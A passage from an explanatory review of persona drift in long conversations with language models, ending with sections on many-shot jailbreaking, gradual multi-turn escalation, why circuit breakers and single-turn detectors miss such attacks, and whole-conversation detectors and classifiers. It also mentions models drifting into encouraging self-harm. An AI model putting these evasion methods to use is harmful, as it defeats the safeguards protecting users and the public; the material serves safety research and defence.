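Feedback can also hold a position steady without making it more extreme. When Ko and Geiping had two copies of a model discuss a topic without assigned sides, the copies settled at a level of support typical of that model and stayed there. With assigned sides, the outcome depended on the model. Grok 4.1 strongly supported the proposal throughout, Gemini and Qwen drifted towards neutrality from either side, and GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes switched to supporting it. In those cases, the GPT models' previous arguments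 did not outweigh the combination of their partner's influence and their own leanings.

A lapse seems to last only if later messages build on it. Simhi and colleagues' figures suggest that a lapse in manner has little effect after a few turns, provided the following replies are back in character. If Marta once answers in six cheerful sentences, she may well be gruff again a few replies later. But if she tells the novelist that the ferry sails at high tide, and the novelist asks for a timetable, the tides are back in the story. Every departure she lists then depends on the mistake, even if she is as surly as ever.

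## Whether drift keeps growing with length

If Marta has lost some of her gruffness by the twentieth message, she may lose more by the two-hundredth or not change any further. The accounts of drift described so far predict different outcomes.

| Account | Expected course as the conversation gets longer |
|---|---|
| Dilution of attention | A decline that slows but never stops, because each doubling of the context halves the opening instructions' share |
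| Accumulating evidence | Little visible change, then a fairly quick shift once another speaker becomes more likely, then little further change |
| Dependence on the latest message | No trend, unless the user's messages themselves change |
| Feedback from earlier replies | A move towards a fixed level, as long as less than the whole trait carries over |

How soon feedback levels off depends on the carry-over, *r*. With *r* = 0.9, a trait takes 22 turns to cover 90% of the distance to its final level.

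Measured drift curves can mislead in two ways. If a hundred conversations each shift suddenly but at different turns, their average score declines smoothly. A curve can also level off even if the persona is still drifting, because a persona that already scores zero can't score any lower.

### Divergence from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argued that drift levels off. They compared a model's predictions at each turn with those of GPT-4.1, which stood in for a model that keeps to its goal. Both models read the same conversation, and each assigns a probability to every possible next token. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

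D = Σ q(y) · log [q(y) / p(y)]

Here q(y) is the tested model's probability for token *y*, and p(y) is the reference model's. If the tested model gives two tokens 90% and 10% while the reference gives them 50% each, D is 0.37. If the models agree exactly, D is zero.

Dongre and colleagues then described how the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

The term g(Dₜ) is any systematic tendency to rise or fall, ηₜ is random variation of limited size, and δₜ is the effect of a reminder. If *g* is negative when the divergence is high and positive when it is low, the divergence keeps returning to an equilibrium, D\*. They derived a limit on its distance from that point:

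|Dₜ − D\*| ≤ λᵗ · |D₀ − D\*| + (ε − δ̄) / (1 − λ)

Here λ lies between 0 and 1, ε is the largest possible random change, and δ̄ is the average strength of the reminders. The first term shrinks with every turn, eventually leaving only the second. The formula fails when reminders are stronger than the noise, because the second term is then negative and a distance can't be less than zero. Yet Dongre and colleagues use this case to explain how reminders lower the equilibrium.

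The experiments used two kinds of conversation. In one, models rewrote a passage over eight turns as exactly three bullet points in an academic tone, while the user asked for an increasingly conversational style. In the other, models played customers of an airline or a shop, each with an assigned profile and goal. One simulated customer gave the booking agent a date of birth it had been told not to disclose.

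In the customer conversations, divergence stayed within a fairly narrow range from early to late turns. Dongre and colleagues repeated these conversations with reminders of the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. The table gives averages over all turns, with a judge model's score for how well the replies matched the customer's profile and goal.

| Model playing the customer | Divergence, no reminders | Divergence, reminders | Score out of 5, no reminders | Score out of 5, reminders |
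|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Reminders lowered divergence by 6% to 12% and raised the judge's scores by 16% to 27%. These averages include the turns before the first reminder, so they understate the immediate effect. Divergence dropped for most models as soon as the reminder appeared, but in some cases it rose again afterwards.

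### What independent noise would look like

Dongre and colleagues looked for a force that pulls the divergence back by fitting a straight line to the rewriting task:

Dₜ₊₁ − Dₜ = a + b·Dₜ + noise

A negative *b* means that divergence tends to fall after it has been high, and −a/b estimates the equilibrium. All six of their fits gave a negative *b*, which they took as evidence of a restoring force.

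But a negative slope would also appear if nothing pulled the divergence back. After someone rolls a six, the next roll will probably be lower, although the die has no memory. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, works out what to expect if each turn's divergence is an independent draw with the same mean and the same variance, σ²:

- The change from one turn to the next has a variance of 2σ², and its covariance with the current level is −σ².
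- The slope is therefore −σ² / σ² = −1.
- The correlation is −σ² / (σ · √2σ) = −0.71, so the line explains 50% of the variation.

The table compares this with the reported fits. Dongre and colleagues give rank correlations, which would be about −0.69 for independent, normally distributed noise.

| | Slope | Rank correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Independent noise** | **−1.00** | **−0.69** | **50%** |
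| GPT-4.1 | −0.96 | −0.32 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1, reminders | −1.25 | −0.89 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.05 | −0.75 | 49% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, reminders | −1.01 | −0.54 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −1.43 | −0.89 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reminders | −2.44 | −0.82 | 54% |

The six rank correlations average −0.70, and the lines explain 53% of the variation on average, almost exactly what noise would produce. The slopes average −1.36, somewhat steeper than −1, but eight turns give only seven changes per fit, too few to estimate a slope precisely. The steepest slope would mean that swings grow by 44% every turn instead of settling down.

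In the feedback formula, the slope equals r − 1, where r is the carry-over. A carry-over of 0.5 would give a slope of −0.5, and a slope of −1 means that nothing carries over. The data therefore support the claim that divergence stays bounded over eight turns, but they don't show that anything reverses it. Eight turns is a short test, though Li and colleagues saw models lose their instructions within eight rounds.

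A flat line may not represent drift at all. Two models that write differently will diverge from the first word, so a constant difference between Llama and GPT-4.1 doesn't show whether Llama has changed. The estimated equilibria were 20.4 for the smaller Llama model and 14.8 for the larger one. With reminders, the smaller model's equilibrium fell to 17.6 but the larger model's rose to 15.7, although the paper describes a consistent downward shift.

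### Snapshots of long coding sessions

*ContextEcho* avoids this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers collected 57 real sessions from 29 people who used Claude Code or Codex CLI, two programs in which a model edits files and runs commands. The sessions had 28 to 2,484 user messages. At chosen points, the researchers asked the model one test question in a copy of the context, then discarded the copy so that the question could not influence the session. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text with the same number of characters and the same turn structure.

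A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how far it kept the usual manner of an assistant. The measure of drift is

gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

The main results use five questions related to coding, such as which programming language the model likes best. After filler, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered that it had no personal preferences, which scored 3. Well into a session, it chose Python because "the feedback loop is instant", which scored 0. This is drift in the default persona's manner. Answers to questions like "Who are you?" changed very little, and answers to factual questions such as 7 times 8 did not change.

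The researchers tested 23 models on one Claude Code session of 9,643 agent steps, where a step is a message from either side. The gap was at least 0.30 for 17 of the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 had one of the largest, at 0.83, and Claude Opus 4.1 had none, at −0.05. But Opus 4.1 already stated preferences freely after filler, scoring only 0.88, so it had little room to fall. All the models read a transcript that Claude had written, so the results for other developers' models show how they respond to Claude's style. Those models may drift differently over sessions of their own.

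The researchers took closely spaced measurements at the start of the session to find out when drift begins. The table gives the gap at six of the eight points they measured.

| Agent step | Sonnet 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Haiku 4.5 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.64 | −0.08 |
| 25 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.80 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 1.00 | −0.24 |
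| 500 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| 1,500 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.12 |

Sonnet 4.6 followed the pattern expected if drift comes from accumulating evidence. It had not drifted after five steps, most of its drift had appeared by step 25, and there was no clear trend afterwards. Sonnet 4.5 had already shifted after a single message, before evidence or feedback could build up. The 95% intervals extend about 0.4 either side of most of these figures, so slower changes could go undetected.

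The researchers then followed Claude Sonnet 5 through all 57 sessions. Its average gap was 0.165. Drift was present at the first of ten evenly spaced checkpoints and was 0.04 smaller in the last third of a session than in the first. Shuffling the session's text, or replacing it with an unrelated real session, changed the gap by less than 0.02. The model therefore seems to respond to being in the middle of any real work, which would explain the drift without a chain of replies that each build on the last.

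*ContextEcho* also separates the effect of the latest message from that of the history before it, which the regressions by Lu and colleagues could not do. The latest message is always the same test question, but the answers differ depending on whether filler or real work came before it, so earlier text affects the answers of at least some models.

The flat trajectory is weaker evidence about length than it appears. The filler is as long as the real text, so any drift caused by length alone would lower both scores equally and leave the gap between them unchanged. The gap therefore can't test dilution. Most of the measurements across the 57 sessions also gave the model a fixed-size window of text rather than everything before the checkpoint. They show that late stretches of a session shift the persona no more than early ones. When the researchers supplied the full text, the gap changed by only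 0.01 from start to end, but the 95% interval ran from −0.17 to 0.18, so growth as large as the average gap remains possible.

### Compaction and a short reminder

Compaction occurred 169 times across 42 of the 57 sessions. On average, the gap was 0.03 smaller after a compaction than before it, with a 95% interval from 0.07 smaller to 0.02 larger. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within 0.08 as no meaningful effect, and concluded that compaction neither resets nor amplifies drift.

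That margin is about half of the average gap, so the result rules out a complete reset but not a substantial reduction. The snapshots in the 9,643-step session could also have missed a reset, because the researchers took each later one 100 steps after a compaction. Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 had both drifted within 25 steps of the start of that session, so they could have drifted again between a reset and the next snapshot.

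The researchers also tried to reverse the drift with a reminder of about 78 tokens, which they call an anchor. It describes the model as an AI without aesthetic preferences and gives an example of a command written without any explanation. They compared it with placebos with the same structure but unrelated content. The scores below are for Sonnet 5 in ten sessions.

| Text inserted into the session | Average score (0–3) |
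|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.54 |
| Placebo: headings for notes | 1.90 |
| Placebo: unit conversions | 2.00 |
| Placebo: short numbered lists | 2.16 |
| Anchor | 2.91 |
| The anchor's instructions given twice, without the demonstration | 2.99 |

A short exchange about converting kilometres to metres recovered a third as much as the anchor did. The anchor also raised the scores of models that had not drifted. Part of its effect is therefore a general reset that any short, orderly exchange can cause. The rest may be simple instruction-following, because the anchor tells the model that it has no aesthetic preferences and the judge deducts points for stating any.

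Still, scores stayed near the maximum for about a hundred further messages, whereas the benefit of restating the session's original goal faded. The anchor's advantage over a placebo disappeared when the researchers tested strict output formats instead of manner. On four formats that the anchor had not demonstrated, Sonnet 5 complied 82% of the time with nothing inserted, 90% with the anchor and 89% with the placebo unit conversions.

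The researchers steered Qwen 3 32B's activations back towards the Assistant end of Lu and colleagues' axis. The projection recovered as intended, but the judge's score unexpectedly fell by 0.24. They tried only one layer and a few strengths, and did not check whether steering had made the text less fluent. Even so, drift in a model's manner during coding may differ from the drift Lu and colleagues measured in conversations about grief or consciousness.

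### How far the judges agree

Five judge models scored Sonnet 5's answers, and their average gaps ranged from −0.12 to 0.17. The consensus gap was 0.04 on the three-point scale for all five judges, and indistinguishable from zero for the Claude and GPT judges alone.

This disagreement weakens the findings on length and compaction more than the finding that drift exists. The length and compaction findings rely mainly on Sonnet 5, and a model that hardly drifts can't be used to test whether drift accumulates or whether compaction removes it. Two other results give firmer support. Qwen 3 32B, scored by a different judge, had an average gap of 0.47 and drifted in all 57 sessions. In the 9,643-step session, the gaps of four Claude models rose about as often as they fell after a compaction, and three of those models drifted strongly.

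Judges do agree when the model drifts strongly and they score enough answers. In a first comparison with only five questions, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 disagreed about the direction of Haiku 4.5's drift. When they scored 250 answers, they put the gap at 0.90 and 0.82. Some effects can be measured without a judge. When the researchers asked for a single command with no introduction, Sonnet 4.6's median reply was 6.8 times as long after the real session as after filler.

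Tests on newer models in July and September 2026, each on ten sessions, gave very different gaps:

| Model | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.16 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-6 | 0.01 |

Newer models don't reliably drift less, since Opus 4.8 barely drifted and Opus 5 drifted the most. Opus 5 also resisted wrong suggestions much better than Sonnet 5 in the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, so a model can evidently keep its answers under pressure and still lose its usual manner.

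### Assigned personas over a hundred rounds

An assigned persona can drift further than the default one, because the model can always revert to its default. Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, had seven models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, for just over a hundred rounds. The models included Gemini 2.5 Flash and versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. In some dialogues an interviewer asked about the character's childhood, values and hopes, and in others the user made ordinary requests, such as a recipe for shortbread or a plan for four days in Lyon.

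They cut each dialogue at ten evenly spaced points, from no history to the full length, and asked the same test questions after each cut, so any change in the answers must come from the history, as in *ContextEcho*. They also ran every dialogue without a persona to see what the default assistant would do.

Judged by their replies within the dialogues, the models played their characters less and less faithfully. With ordinary requests, fidelity was significantly lower by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews it became significantly lower only in the final rounds. Three findings suggest that the models were returning to the default persona:

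- **Personality.** On a personality questionnaire, their answers moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model without a persona.
- **Wording.** A program searched for word patterns that distinguished the character's replies from the default assistant's. It found 41% fewer at the end than at the start.
- **Safety.** At the start, Gemma 3 27B answered as Lestat when the user asked how to kill someone painfully. After 102 rounds it refused. It also refused by then to help stage a massacre for a television programme, which it had done earlier as another character.

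This drift grows with length, but it has a limit, because a model can't become less like Lestat than a model that isn't playing him. The models had not reached that limit after a hundred rounds, when more than half of the distinguishing patterns remained. The dialogues were longer than 99.99% of those in a large collection of real chats, so few users would have conversations that long.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest dilution as a possible cause. Even the longest dialogue, at 110,000 tokens, fit well within the model's context window, so the character description was never cut off. But the two kinds of dialogue still differed at the same number of tokens, which dilution alone can't explain. A request for a recipe prompts the sort of answer the default assistant gives, and each answer becomes an example for later replies, whereas an interviewer's questions give the model new chances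 to speak as Lestat. Larger models lost less of their characters, though even the largest lost some.

The user's messages were fixed in advance, so they did not respond to what the model wrote. Another model did most of the scoring. Its scores agreed substantially with a human rater's overall, but only slightly on the quality of answers to general instructions.

Personas defined by tone may fade in the same way. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) told three models to be either sarcastic or cold and replayed 100 scripts of 100 user messages each. They call the tendency of such styles to move back towards a warmer default "regression-to-default". The software kept only a sliding window of recent turns in the context. Once the window was full, dilution could no longer increase, but the model's early replies in the assigned style also dropped out.

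### Level and falling curves in other tasks

Studies of narrower behaviour disagree about whether drift grows with length, partly because they cover different ranges of conversation length. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals, in conversations that already contained 5 to 50 verdicts, mostly "yes" or mostly "no". The earlier verdicts moved the next one towards the majority by about five percentage points on average, and 50 of them had no more effect than five.

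If evidence simply accumulated, the effect would grow with length. In the formula by Bigelow and colleagues, with an α of 0.5, 50 examples carry about three times as much evidence as five. Fading influence of older feedback doesn't explain the level curve either, because five one-sided verdicts had the same effect at the start of a 50-turn history as at the end. Temkit links the curve to the equilibria of Dongre and colleagues, but did not test fewer than five turns, where any rise must have happened. The effect is also small enough to depend on how one treats the 7% of replies that the scoring program could not read, and in the worst case it would nearly vanish.

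People and models also match each other's style to a roughly constant degree throughout a conversation. *Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (2026) measured how closely each message followed the style of the one before, in real chats in eight languages. Matching showed no general trend over the conversation, although Russian speakers and their models converged more as they went on, and Portuguese speakers diverged. We would expect a constant level of matching if style depended mainly on the latest message.

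Instruction-following clearly declines over long conversations, though it shows no decline in short ones. *ComplexIF* (2026) found no effect of length between 4 and 10 user turns. The success rate rose by 0.53 percentage points per turn (standard error 0.46), so a fall of about two points over the whole range remains possible. *SEQUOR* (2026) followed conversations for 50 turns, and accuracy kept falling even when the user set only one constraint, in the first message. When the user added or replaced constraints during the conversation, accuracy fell by an average of 27% from the first turn to the last. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost up to 12% in most conditions. These results count against a general rule that drift soon levels off.

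The stage a conversation has reached can matter more than its length. *Voice-Based Conversational Agents as AI Care Assistants* (2026) labelled departures from the assistant's intended role in 449 care sessions, which averaged about ten replies each. In physical wellness sessions, departures rose from 3% of replies in the first tenth to 38% about two-thirds of the way through. In sessions about the person's past, they never exceeded 6%. In most types of session, departures peaked after the midpoint but before the end, so the task at that stage is a likelier cause than the number of turns.

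Lu and colleagues found that a few of their writing conversations began away from the Assistant end of the main component of the role vectors and later moved back towards it. Neither dilution nor accumulated drift predicts this, but a change in what the user asks for could cause it.

A single average for a conversation would hide all of these patterns. *Model vs. User* (2026) gave an assistant and a simulated user opposing values, such as independence and security. On average over the conversation, all three models tested as the assistant kept to the value in their system prompt. But two of them expressed that value strongly at the start and largely gave it up well before the end.

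## How long conversations are used to override a model's training

An attacker can also use a long context to change a model's behaviour deliberately. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to answer requests it has learned to refuse. Many-shot jailbreaking fills the context with examples of an assistant complying with such requests, while gradual escalation works up to a harmful request over several turns. Neither method requires the model to play a character, unlike the persona-based jailbreaks that activation capping reduced.

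### Many-shot jailbreaking

Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed in *Many-shot Jailbreaking* that in-context learning can undermine refusals. Their prompts began with invented exchanges in which an assistant complied with harmful requests, and ended with a new harmful request. Five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. About 128 examples were enough to make all five models they tested give the harmful answers to yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy. Attacks of this length became practical during 2023, when the largest context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million.

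Anil and colleagues measured the probability P that a model would give a particular harmful reply after n examples. Averaged over many requests, it followed a power law:

−log P = C · n^(−α) + K

The left side is large when the harmful reply is unlikely and falls towards zero as the reply becomes certain. C sets how high it starts, α sets how quickly it falls as examples are added, and K is a level it never falls below. If K is zero, the relationship is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, with a slope of −α and an intercept that depends on C.

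The same kind of curve appeared when models learned harmless tasks, such as answering trivia and logic questions, from examples. This suggests that the attack relies on ordinary in-context learning and not on a separate flaw in safety training. Many processes produce power laws, so the shared curve isn't proof. But if the mechanism is shared, a developer can't block it without also stopping the model from learning useful tasks from examples. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples to learn.

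The range of subjects in the examples also mattered. Examples about discrimination alone did not get the model to answer requests about deception, but examples from a mixture of other subjects did. We would expect this if the model was inferring what kind of assistant was speaking, because an assistant that complies on one subject may still refuse on others.

### Why more training may only delay the attack

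Anil and colleagues tried to remove the weakness with further training, first on ordinary conversations and then on instances of the attack paired with harmless replies. Both kinds of training raised C, which makes a harmful reply less likely at the start. Neither changed α much, so the model kept learning from harmful examples at about the same rate.

The invented figures below show why this matters. They give the probability of a harmful answer when K is zero.

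| Examples | Before training (C = 8, α = 0.5) | C doubled | α halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 0.03% | 0.3% |
| 16 | 14% | 2% | 2% |
| 64 | 37% | 14% | 6% |
| 256 | 61% | 37% | 14% |
| 1,024 | 78% | 61% | 24% |

Doubling C lowers the probability at every length, but an attacker can cancel the effect by using four times as many examples, so reaching 37% takes 256 examples instead of 64. Halving α instead raises the number to 4,096, and an α of zero would make extra examples useless. A higher K would also give lasting protection, because the probability cannot exceed e^(−K), which is 5% when K is 3. Training did not noticeably change K either.

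In the formula for accumulating evidence, raising C is like strengthening the prior, which postpones a change of persona but doesn't prevent it. The delay may be enough if an attacker needs more examples than fit in the context window. But context windows have grown, and combining many-shot jailbreaking with another jailbreak can reduce the number of examples needed.

Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, got a more hopeful result by training Llama 3.1 8B on about 4,000 conversations, some ordinary and some containing the attack followed by a proper reply. This reduced the slope on all four datasets and often eliminated it. After 48 examples of an assistant insulting its user, judge models rated at most 4% of the original model's replies as appropriate, and at least 97% of the trained model's. The trained model could still learn a harmless number task from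 examples. In long ordinary chats, however, the judges preferred the original model's replies more than twice as often as the trained model's.

Ackerman and Panickssery think their training worked better than that of Anil and colleagues because it included attacks with unfamiliar labels for the speakers. The number of examples in the training attacks could also explain the difference. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with 8 to 65 examples and tested up to 48, which was within the training range. Anil and colleagues trained on at most ten examples and tested up to 30. On one dataset, Ackerman and Panickssery's trained model still became slightly more likely to give a harmful reply with each added example, and they projected that the attack would start to work again at about 256 examples.

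### Gradual escalation

Some later models resist many-shot jailbreaking much better than they resist gradual escalation. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on two collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of attacks that a judge model rated successful.

| Model | Many-shot, HarmBench | Many-shot, AdvBench | Gradual, HarmBench | Gradual, AdvBench |
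|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.5 | 74.8 | 77.0 | 86.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 43.5 | 48.8 | 46.0 |
| GPT-4o | 10.2 | 10.1 | 46.0 | 100.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5 | 10.2 | 57.0 | 88.9 |

The many-shot figures are less certain than they look, because the paper gives Qwen's 39.5% as the result with 32 examples but elsewhere reports 22.0% with 32 examples and 39.5% with 256. That discrepancy is too small to explain the contrast for GPT-4o and Gemini, although both models are now well behind the best current models.

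In gradual escalation, no single message has to look harmful. Each message builds on what the model has already said, so the conversation supplies the context that a direct request would have to state openly. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined how gradual escalation affects the activations of Llama 3 8B and a version of it with additional safety training.

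Bullwinkel and colleagues first trained classifiers on model activations from thousands of single exchanges, half of them harmful and half benign. The classifiers labelled 99.7% of test tokens correctly for the original model and 99.9% for the second version. These figures may be too high, because the researchers seem to have split the data by token, so tokens from the same reply could appear in both the training and test sets. Still, the classifiers clearly separated the two kinds of single exchange.

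Next they took five conversations in which gradual escalation had succeeded. They kept the final harmful reply identical and varied how many of the earlier turns the model read before it. As they included more turns, the classifiers tended to label fewer of the reply's tokens as harmful, and the number usually dropped sharply as soon as they added one earlier turn. With the whole conversation, the activations for the harmful reply were more like those for benign text.

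### Why defences trained on single turns miss it

The second version of Llama had circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model so that its activations for harmful text point in a very different direction than before. This disrupts the model's output when it starts to write something harmful. In earlier work that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, circuit breakers cut the average success rate of unfamiliar single-turn attacks to 3.8%. Automated attacks that escalated gradually succeeded 54.2% of the time against the version with circuit breakers and 64.2% of the time against the original.

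The classifier results suggest why the defence fails against gradual conversations. In single-turn training data, a harmful reply follows an open request for it, so the defence learns to respond to the activations that the request and reply produce together. After a gradual conversation, the same reply produces activations that look benign, so the defence isn't triggered. When the history was replaced with an open request for the harmful content, the classifiers consistently labelled a larger share of tokens harmful.

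Bullwinkel and colleagues tested whether the model complies because it is trying to be consistent with its own earlier replies. They removed the markers that show who wrote each message and presented the whole history as one message from the user. The classifiers' results were nearly identical, so the text of the conversation matters, but it makes almost no difference whether the format attributes part of it to the assistant. When they instead prevented the model from attending to its earlier replies, the final reply looked more harmful in some conversations but changed little in others, where the user's messages probably had most of the influence.

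Five conversations and two versions of one 8-billion-parameter model are limited evidence for general claims. The researchers also chose conversations in which the attack had worked. Circuit breakers act on activations that look harmful, so an attack that gets past them almost necessarily produced activations that look benign. The original Llama showed the same trend, which makes it less likely that this selection fully explains the result.

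Another problem is that the classifiers were trained only on single exchanges, so they may respond to the presence of earlier turns, whatever those turns contain, as some of the classifiers for truth did. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifiers could be picking up something other than harmfulness. Placing harmless, unrelated turns before the same reply would help to distinguish a response to harmfulness from a response to earlier turns.

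*Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a larger study using GradSafe, a detector for single prompts. GradSafe calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it more likely to agree to a request, then compares that change with the one typical of unsafe requests. On 149 successful escalations against Llama 3.1 8B, scoring each user message separately distinguished attacks from real chats no better than chance. Scoring three messages together gave an AUROC of 0.31, so the attacks usually looked safer than real chats. GradSafe scored only the user's messages, but in these attacks the harmful content typically appears first in the model's reply.

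### How the attacks differ from ordinary drift

Many-shot jailbreaking relies on the same sensitivity to examples that kept Llama 3 70B writing in a required style after 49 replies in that style. But its examples are far more uniform than the turns of a chat, and the model wrote none of them. In a real conversation, a refusal gives the model more evidence that the assistant is the kind that refuses. A long conversation can even restore refusals, as it did when Gemma played the vampire Lestat.

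Gradual escalation exploits the same abilities that keep a conversation coherent. A model has to interpret each message in light of earlier ones, and through accommodation it can accept premises that nobody has argued for. The next request then builds on the model's replies. The conversations in which Qwen and Llama came to encourage isolation and self-harm escalated in a similar way, though nobody was attacking the models.

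Unlike ordinary drift, an attack is steered by someone who chooses each message in response to the model's last reply. In the feedback formula, partial carry-over makes a trait level off only if *b*, its strength without carry-over, stays the same. An attacker can keep raising *b*, so the levelling off seen in some studies of drift doesn't guarantee safety against attacks.

Both attacks may have a similar effect on activations. Chen and colleagues added harmful examples before a fixed request and measured the activations at the request's last token in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. With one example, the activations lay among those of harmful requests. With 16, they lay among those of benign requests, and with 2, 4 and 8 they fell in order between the two groups. Bullwinkel and colleagues found a similar shift as they added turns, though both studies defined "harmful" and "benign" using requests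 without any context.

Chen and colleagues describe the shift as a temporary equivalent of training on the harmful examples. Their derivation is approximate and holds only for small changes, but it led them to a defence that adds one example of a refusal to the context. Many-shot attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 58.0% of the time when the refusal was at the start of the context and 4.2% when it was at the end, after the harmful request. The success rate of gradual escalation attacks fell from 71.5% to zero.

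They attribute this to a correction of the request's activations, but a refusal placed after the request can't change those activations, because in these models later tokens don't affect the computation for earlier ones. It must act on the tokens that begin the reply. If recent text simply has more influence, that would also explain why the refusal works at the end and fails at the start.

### Detection over whole conversations

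A detector that checks the whole conversation could detect a pattern that isn't visible in any single message, but it is hard to do this without also blocking ordinary users. Sheta and colleagues set a threshold for the detector GradSafe that flagged 8.7% of harmless conversations written by a language model, but the same threshold flagged 90.9% of real chats. Real users role-play, discuss sensitive subjects and sometimes paste in text that resembles an attack. A few of the chats did contain jailbreak attempts, but far too few to explain the difference.

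Giving a jailbreak detector more of the conversation doesn't reliably improve it. For attacks written by people, GradSafe's AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.81 when it scored messages one at a time and 0.74 when it scored all the user's messages together. On Qwen2.5 7B, scoring them together did better, but both results were close to chance. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026), including the user's earlier messages cut the false alarm rate from 51.2% to 22.0% and slightly increased the number of attacks caught. Those percentages are consistent with a test of only 82 harmless conversations, in which false alarms fell from 42 to 18.

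How a detector combines the turns may explain the disagreement. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that summarises each turn separately and then uses attention to give more weight to the turns and words that matter. It caught 92.1% of attacks, with false alarms on 2.8% of harmless conversations. With a plain average over turns instead of attention, it caught 75.6%, with false alarms on 4.6%. In an average, many harmless turns dilute the signal from a few suspicious ones, which is also how Sheta and colleagues explain their result on Llama.

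Claude Opus 4.7, used as a detector on the same 14,038 conversations, caught 78.3% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 5.8%. Hu and colleagues, who work for the security company Zscaler, designed the benchmark. It includes the same kinds of synthetic attacks as their detector's training data, which gives their detector an advantage over a general model. Other recent detectors have similar or higher false-alarm rates. In a comparison in *SpecGuard* (2026), existing defences flagged between 4% and 24% of harmless conversations on two test sets. SafeDream, which tracks a conversation across turns, caught about 90% of attacks on each test set, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% and 8.0%.

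Rates like these cause more problems in practice than in a benchmark where two in five conversations are attacks. If one conversation in a thousand were an attack, a detector with the rates Hu and colleagues report would catch 921 of the 1,000 attacks in a million conversations, but it would also flag about 28,000 harmless conversations. Only about 3% of the conversations it flagged would be attacks.

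*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) describes a system that updates a safety score after every turn and ends the conversation if the score falls to a threshold. The developer chooses γ, the share of attacks to stop before the model gives an unsafe reply, then collects *n* attacks and marks the first unsafe reply in each. The threshold is set so that the system stops at least (n + 1)·γ of these attacks before that reply. With 99 attacks and a γ of 95%, it must stop 95. A new attack then has at least a 95% chance of being stopped in time. That chance is an average over the sets of attacks the developer might have collected.

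This guarantee holds whatever the score measures, but it doesn't limit false alarms, so a system that immediately ended every conversation would satisfy it. It also requires new attacks to come from the same source as the collected ones. GradSafe did fairly well on attacks written by people and failed on automated escalation, so a threshold set using human-written attacks would not give the guaranteed protection against automated ones.

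### What Anthropic reports about its own safeguards

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for an Anthropic system that reads replies in the context of the conversation. Its classifiers check for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous system checked the user's input and the model's output separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text or by having the model answer in terms that seemed harmless when read without the question.

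The new system's first stage is an activation classifier, which adds little computation because it reuses what the model has already computed. It passes suspicious exchanges to a second stage that combines an activation classifier with a separate language model. The system flagged 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. Even if all those flags were mistaken, the false-alarm rate would be far below those of the academic detectors. The comparison is loose, however, because Anthropic's classifiers cover a narrow range of subjects and most of its traffic is unrelated to those subjects.

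People paid to attack the system spent more than 1,700 hours on it. None found a single method that got answers to all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. Experts working outside the paid programme did find methods that worked across the questions against an earlier two-stage version, using substantial effort and automated tools.

The evidence that reading the exchange as a whole made the difference is weaker. In an earlier comparison, attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against separate input and output classifiers, and 2 in 226,000 against a classifier that read input and output together. At the first rate, 226,000 attempts would turn up about four, so finding only two could easily be chance.

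The two systems in that comparison also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, both of which Anthropic has since replaced. All of these tests measure the classifiers and the model together, so a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model itself has become better at refusing after a long conversation. A developer who runs an open model without such classifiers gets none of their protection.

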